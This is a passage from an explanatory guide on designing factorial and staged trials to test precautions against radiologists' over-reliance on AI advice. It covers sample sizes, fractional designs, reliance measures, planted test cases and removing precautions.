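| Effect to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 points | 196 |
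| Interaction of 20 points | 196 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 784 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 3,136 |

In the hospital's trial, the alert reduces the miss rate by 12 percentage points without the display but by only two with it, so the interaction is ten points. With 200 radiologists, the hospital would have about a 29% chance of detecting this interaction.

Small trials also overestimate the interactions they detect. Gelman calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such an interaction reaches statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

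Designers will often look for a partial loss, where one precaution weakens another without cancelling it. The statistics blog Data Colada gives the example of an effect that researchers first found with 100 people. If a second factor removes 70% of that effect, detecting the loss with the same statistical power takes 800 people. By the same arithmetic, detecting a loss of half the effect would take 1,600.

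CADIO calls it a misconception that factorial trials always have less power for interactions than for main effects. This is consistent with Gelman because CADIO is comparing regression coefficients of equal size, with each precaution coded as −1 or +1. With that coding, the coefficient for a main effect is half of the difference between groups, while the coefficient for an interaction is a quarter of the difference between differences. An interaction with the same coefficient as a main effect is therefore twice as large, and the table gives the same sample size for both.

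A hospital has to decide whether its trial is meant to test several precautions efficiently or to measure how they interact. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that a trial generally cannot do both. They also warn that testing more interactions produces more false positives. Twelve precautions form 66 pairs, so about three pairs would appear to interact by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The hospital should use its matrix of precautions and causes to name the two or three most worrying pairs in advance, then report the size of each interaction with its confidence interval. An interval that runs from no interference to a complete loss of benefit would be disappointing, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only "no significant interaction", because readers can see how uncertain the result is.

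### Running only some of the combinations

Each extra precaution doubles the number of groups, so five precautions need 32. A fractional factorial trial uses only some of the combinations, chosen by a mathematical rule. As a result, certain effects are confounded, so researchers cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the hospital runs only groups 2, 3, 5 and 8, with 50 people in each. It estimates the effect of the first reading by comparing groups 5 and 8, where misses average 37%, with groups 2 and 3, where they average 40%. The first reading seems to reduce misses by three percentage points instead of eight. Each group with the first reading has either both of the other precautions or neither, while each group without it has exactly one. The estimate for the first reading therefore includes the interference between the display and the alert, and the hospital might drop its most useful precaution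 because the other two interfere with each other.

This half-sized trial still needs 200 people. CADIO's *Under what circumstances might I want to use a fractional factorial design* stresses that a fractional design reduces the number of groups, not the number of participants. CADIO suggests considering one when testing five or more precautions. With five, researchers can choose 16 of the 32 groups so that each main effect is confounded only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one.

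Interactions among so many factors are usually small, but not always. NAQC's *Newsroom*, a digest of research on quitting smoking, reports a trial of four treatments with 517 smokers that found few main effects but a significant four-way interaction. A designer who suspects that precautions interfere with one another should be especially slow to assume that interactions are negligible. If the precautions are software settings, testing every combination may take little extra work.

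### Choosing a package

Behavioural medicine uses the multiphase optimization strategy, or MOST, to get from such a trial to a decision. Guastaferro and colleagues describe three phases. In the preparation phase, researchers list candidate components, set out how each should work, and state what the final package must achieve and within what limits. The optimization phase is usually a factorial trial. In the evaluation phase, researchers test the chosen package against a suitable alternative, typically in an ordinary two-group trial.

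In a hypothetical example, a team wants clinics to offer more patients help with quitting smoking. The team tests four measures in 16 groups of clinics. With all four at full strength, every patient gets help, but doctors' time is scarce, so the team settles for one supervision visit instead of three, which reaches 75% of patients. The method compares packages by their expected results and costs rather than keeping every component with a statistically significant effect.

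The best package for the hospital likewise depends on its limits. If radiologists can spare 50 extra seconds per scan, the best package is the alert with the first reading (30% missed). If they can spare only 45, it is the display with the first reading (34% missed), so a precaution that does harm in one package can be worth including in another. If they can spare only 30, the alert alone is best.

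The winner's result is probably too good, because the best of eight results tends to be partly luck. With 25 people in a group, each miss rate has a standard error of five points, so the hospital cannot reliably tell 30% from 32%. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the evaluation phase.

### What to measure

A precaution can leave overall accuracy unchanged and still make a system more dangerous. In this invented comparison, radiologists read 1,000 scans with and without a new reminder to question the software's marks:

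| | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Omission errors: unmarked cancer missed | 20 | 34 |
| Commission errors: false mark accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Correct advice rejected: marked cancer dismissed | 10 | 20 |
| Total errors | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |
| Seconds per scan | 60 | 75 |
| Broken ribs missed (of 50) | 10 | 16 |

The reminder spares 24 healthy people a needless follow-up but causes the radiologists to miss 24 more cancers. They also take longer and miss more broken ribs, which the software does not check for and the accuracy figure does not include. A trial should include cases the software does not cover and a comparison group that works without it.

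*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance, which includes rejecting correct advice. The review included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so other studies probably report these outcomes less often.

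Final answers alone cannot distinguish someone who recognises good advice from someone who would have given the right answer anyway. Many researchers therefore record people's answers before and after the advice, and calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her answer.

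In Chen and colleagues' meal-planning experiment, people kept 109 of the 203 right answers that the AI contradicted, so their relative self-reliance was 54%.

Asking for a first answer is itself a precaution, however, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked for one. They therefore tested explanations or confidence displays together with a forced first judgement, even if the researchers thought of it only as a measurement. This can change the result. For example, the visible apartment formula did no detectable harm when people had priced the apartments first. If people will not record a first answer in normal use, researchers can instead estimate their unaided answers from a separate group that works without the AI.

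### Short experiments with too many errors

People take weeks to get used to a precaution, but most experiments last less than an hour. The Tesla drivers got better at answering reminders in time over a month, which a one-hour test would have missed. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have seldom studied how reliance changes with use. Designers should measure the same people in the first week and again after two or three months, and base decisions on the later figures.

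AI systems also make far more errors in experiments than in most real work. The mammogram readers got wrong advice on 12 of 50 scans, and the AI-trained doctors on up to half of their cases. Researchers use high error rates so that enough participants see an error. If an AI were wrong once in 100 cases and each person saw 50, about 60% of people would never see one. But people who often see errors have more reason to check the AI's advice and less reason to trust it, so the experiments may underestimate complacency. They may also overestimate how many errors a precaution prevents and underestimate how much good advice it makes people reject.

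One solution is to let people work for a long time with a system that is nearly always right, then introduce a single error and count how many catch it. This measures what people do before they have learned that the system fails. But each person provides only one yes-or-no result, which raises the standard deviation from 25 points to about 50 and multiplies every sample size in the earlier table by four. Detecting even the main effect of ten points then requires 784 people.

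Few researchers can recruit that many experts. The experiments in the review had 309 participants on average, and 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers. Crowd workers make large samples affordable, but they have no professional habits that could erode, and their mistakes don't harm patients. A sensible compromise is to look for interactions between precautions in a large online experiment, then check the most important one with a smaller number of professionals over several weeks.

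### Planted test cases

After deployment, real errors are usually too rare to show whether people are still paying attention. Bombs are similarly rare in airport luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb or weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the machine shows screeners a message when they detect a planted image, miss one, or raise an alarm when none was planted. Anthropic applied the same idea to software by planting dangerous commands.

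Planted images can measure vigilance over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer prohibited items after ten minutes, and their detection then declined at an increasing rate. The EU limits continuous screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes within those 20 minutes.

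Measuring one person's detection rate precisely takes many planted cases. If a radiologist is shown 20 planted cancers in a month and finds 16, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. Finding 80% of 240 planted cancers over a year would narrow that range to between 75% and 85%.

Planted cases also change the vigilance they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less willing to report one, so planting more should make them more willing. The messages also give screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. Airports deliberately use planted images to improve detection as well as to monitor it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales,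 in *One year later*, trace it to proposals for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

The evidence that planted images produce a lasting improvement is weaker than the evidence that they can reveal a decline. A high detection rate for planted bombs does not prove that screeners find more real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some planted images look artificial. A screener might learn to recognise these without getting better at finding bombs. An airport could test this by planting images more often for some screeners than for others, then sending real objects through in covert tests.

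For the same reason, a hospital should treat planted cases as one of its precautions. If every reader in a trial gets planted cases, the trial measures how well the alert works alongside them, and the result may not hold once the hospital stops planting them. A planted cancer must never reach a patient's record, so the software has to reveal and remove it as soon as the radiologist has answered.

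### Introducing and removing precautions in stages

A group of hospitals that has decided to adopt two precautions can still learn from how it introduces them. If every department starts on the same day, nobody can separate the effect of the precautions from a change in patients or staff. The hospitals can instead put eight departments in random order and introduce the precautions in stages:

| Months | Departments 1–2 | Departments 3–4 | Departments 5–6 | Departments 7–8 |
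|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 4–6 | Alert | Display | Neither | Neither |
| 7–9 | Both | Both | Alert | Display |
| 10–12 | Both | Both | Both | Both |

Managers can compare each precaution alone with neither in months 4 to 6, and both precautions with each one alone in months 7 to 9. They can combine these comparisons to estimate the interaction. In the last three months, half of the departments have had both precautions for a while and the other half have only recently started using both, so a difference between the halves may reflect adaptation. The estimates will be rough with only eight departments, because colleagues influence one another, so 20 readers in one department provide less information than 20 in different ones.

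Software can also switch a precaution on or off at random for each case. Guastaferro and colleagues list this design, the micro-randomised trial, among the options for the optimization phase. It suits effects that end with the case, such as whether an alert makes a reader look again. It measures trust and habit poorly because they carry over to the next scan. A reader may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that the scan is clear, so a hospital should withhold alerts only on scans that someone else will read independently.

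Precautions accumulate unless somebody tests whether they are still needed. In a trial removal, a few randomly chosen departments drop one precaution for a fixed period and restore it if missed cancers reach a set limit. The trial measures what the precaution adds to everything else now in place, after people have adapted to it.

The effect of removing a precaution may differ from the effect of introducing it. Suppose radiologists missed 20% of cancers before they had the alert and 12% with it. In the first month after its removal they missed 24%, because they had come to rely on it, and six months later they missed 21%. Based on the first month, the alert seems to prevent 12 missed cancers in 100, but its lasting benefit is closer to nine. Managers can still use the higher figure to plan for the alert failing without warning. If they remove it deliberately, they should tell the radiologists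 exactly when it will stop, or the radiologists will go on treating the absence of an alert as a sign that a scan is clear.
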